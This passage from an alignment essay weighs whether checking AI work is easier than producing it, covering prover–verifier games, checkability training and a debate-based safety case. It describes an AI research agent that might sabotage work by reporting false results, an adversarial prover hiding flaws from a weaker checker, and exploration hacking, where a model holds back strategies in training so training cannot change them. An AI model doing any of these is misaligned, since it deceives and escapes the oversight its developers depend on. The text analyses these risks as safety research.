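Many of these replies assume that judging work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2024 paper, defends this assumption in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He argues that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program written by a model, but if another model points out a possible bug, they can decide whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it. Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, such as a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but a moment to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build although anyone can quickly see whether it works.

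Christiano made the broadest claim, that in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Christiano called this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident".

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects this in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He thinks that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed when he bought it and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects people who hand alignment research to AI to get work with flaws they don't notice either, because they don't know what to look for. He gives "approximately-zero probability" to Christiano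 being basically right, though he still thinks handing over most alignment work has a real chance of succeeding.

In the discussion under the post, Wentworth gives more examples. Someone choosing a fridge can't write down a test for which one best serves their long-term values. If a hundred workers each build one part of a product and it fails, a worker may not be able to tell, even afterwards, whether their part was at fault. A customer who pays for a program could in principle have it formally verified, but stating exactly what the program should do is often as much work as writing it. The VeriContest benchmark supports this last point, since its median specification was nearly as long as its median program.

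Other commenters objected that choosing a fridge isn't a well-defined problem, so it can't show that checking solutions to well-defined problems is hard. One pointed out that a buyer needn't find every possible improvement, because a flawed fridge is still far better than one the buyer could have built.

Both sides can be partly right, because checking can be much easier than doing and still not be easy enough to rely on. Journal referees, for example, missed most of the errors that researchers planted. Whether this matters depends on how much harm a missed error would do. A buyer can live with a noisy fridge, but a missed flaw in the design of a very capable AI might be impossible to correct.

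Checking an answer can be harder than producing it when the producer doesn't have to support it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. Likewise, multiplying two large secret primes is easy, but no publicly known practical method lets someone who sees only the product confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Checking becomes easy if the producer has to supply support. The person who multiplied the primes can include them, and a customer can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Prover–verifier games also require this support, so these examples are weak evidence against them.

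An adversary is a more serious problem, because it can put all its effort into hiding one flaw while the checker has to cover everything. A second model can point out flaws, but confirming and fixing them one by one doesn't show that none are left. Researchers could test the limits of this help by looking for software security flaws that a competent reviewer still can't recognise after someone points them out, and checking that each flaw is real by carrying out the attack. If such flaws were common, pointing out errors would be much less useful than Leike hopes.

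For checkability training, the dispute is again about whether the correct answers are already known. Wentworth's manufacturer resembles a prover trained against a buyer who doesn't know what to look for. The training could teach the buyer by repeatedly showing it bad products that look good, but only if someone already knows which products are bad.

### Use in safety cases

A developer relying on checkability training would have to explain why it was enough. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* uses the term "safety case" for a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team says it will sketch safety cases for promising methods to find the gaps in them. The agenda also says that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most tasks).

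The sketch closest to checkability training uses debate instead. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Their argument needs four claims to hold:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
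3. The agent stays about as honest while in use, because its training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth claim. If one research result in 1,000 is wrong and slips through, the company can expect about five such errors over 5,000 results, and it can probably correct them later. If each of those 5,000 tasks instead carried a one-in-1,000 chance of irreversible harm, the chance of at least one disaster would be over 99%. A blog post, also called *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, limits the sketch to a system that isn't extremely superhuman and is used internally for alignment research.

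The same argument would be harder to make for checkability training, because continuing to train a model while it is in use would need correct answers to new research questions. In debate, an opponent's criticism is supposed to help the judge without such answers. Kirchner and colleagues note that their verifier sees one argument at a time, which is closer to what researchers call consultancy than to debate. They cite a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues in which debate helped human judges more than consultancy did.

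Buhl and colleagues also need a solution to exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training can't change how it uses them. Checkability training has the same problem. OpenAI ends training when the sneaky prover can no longer fool the verifier, but a prover that was holding back would also fail to fool it.

OpenAI's 2024 paper and announcement describe an experiment and don't report using the method in a product. DeepSeek trained its 2025 proof-writing model against a learned verifier, but that verifier was about as capable as the model it judged. In 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was using a "universal verifier", a language model that researches and grades another model's answers. The reports gave few technical details and didn't show that the verifier was weaker than the model it graded or had been trained against a sneaky prover.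 It isn't publicly clear whether any laboratory trains its commercial models this way.
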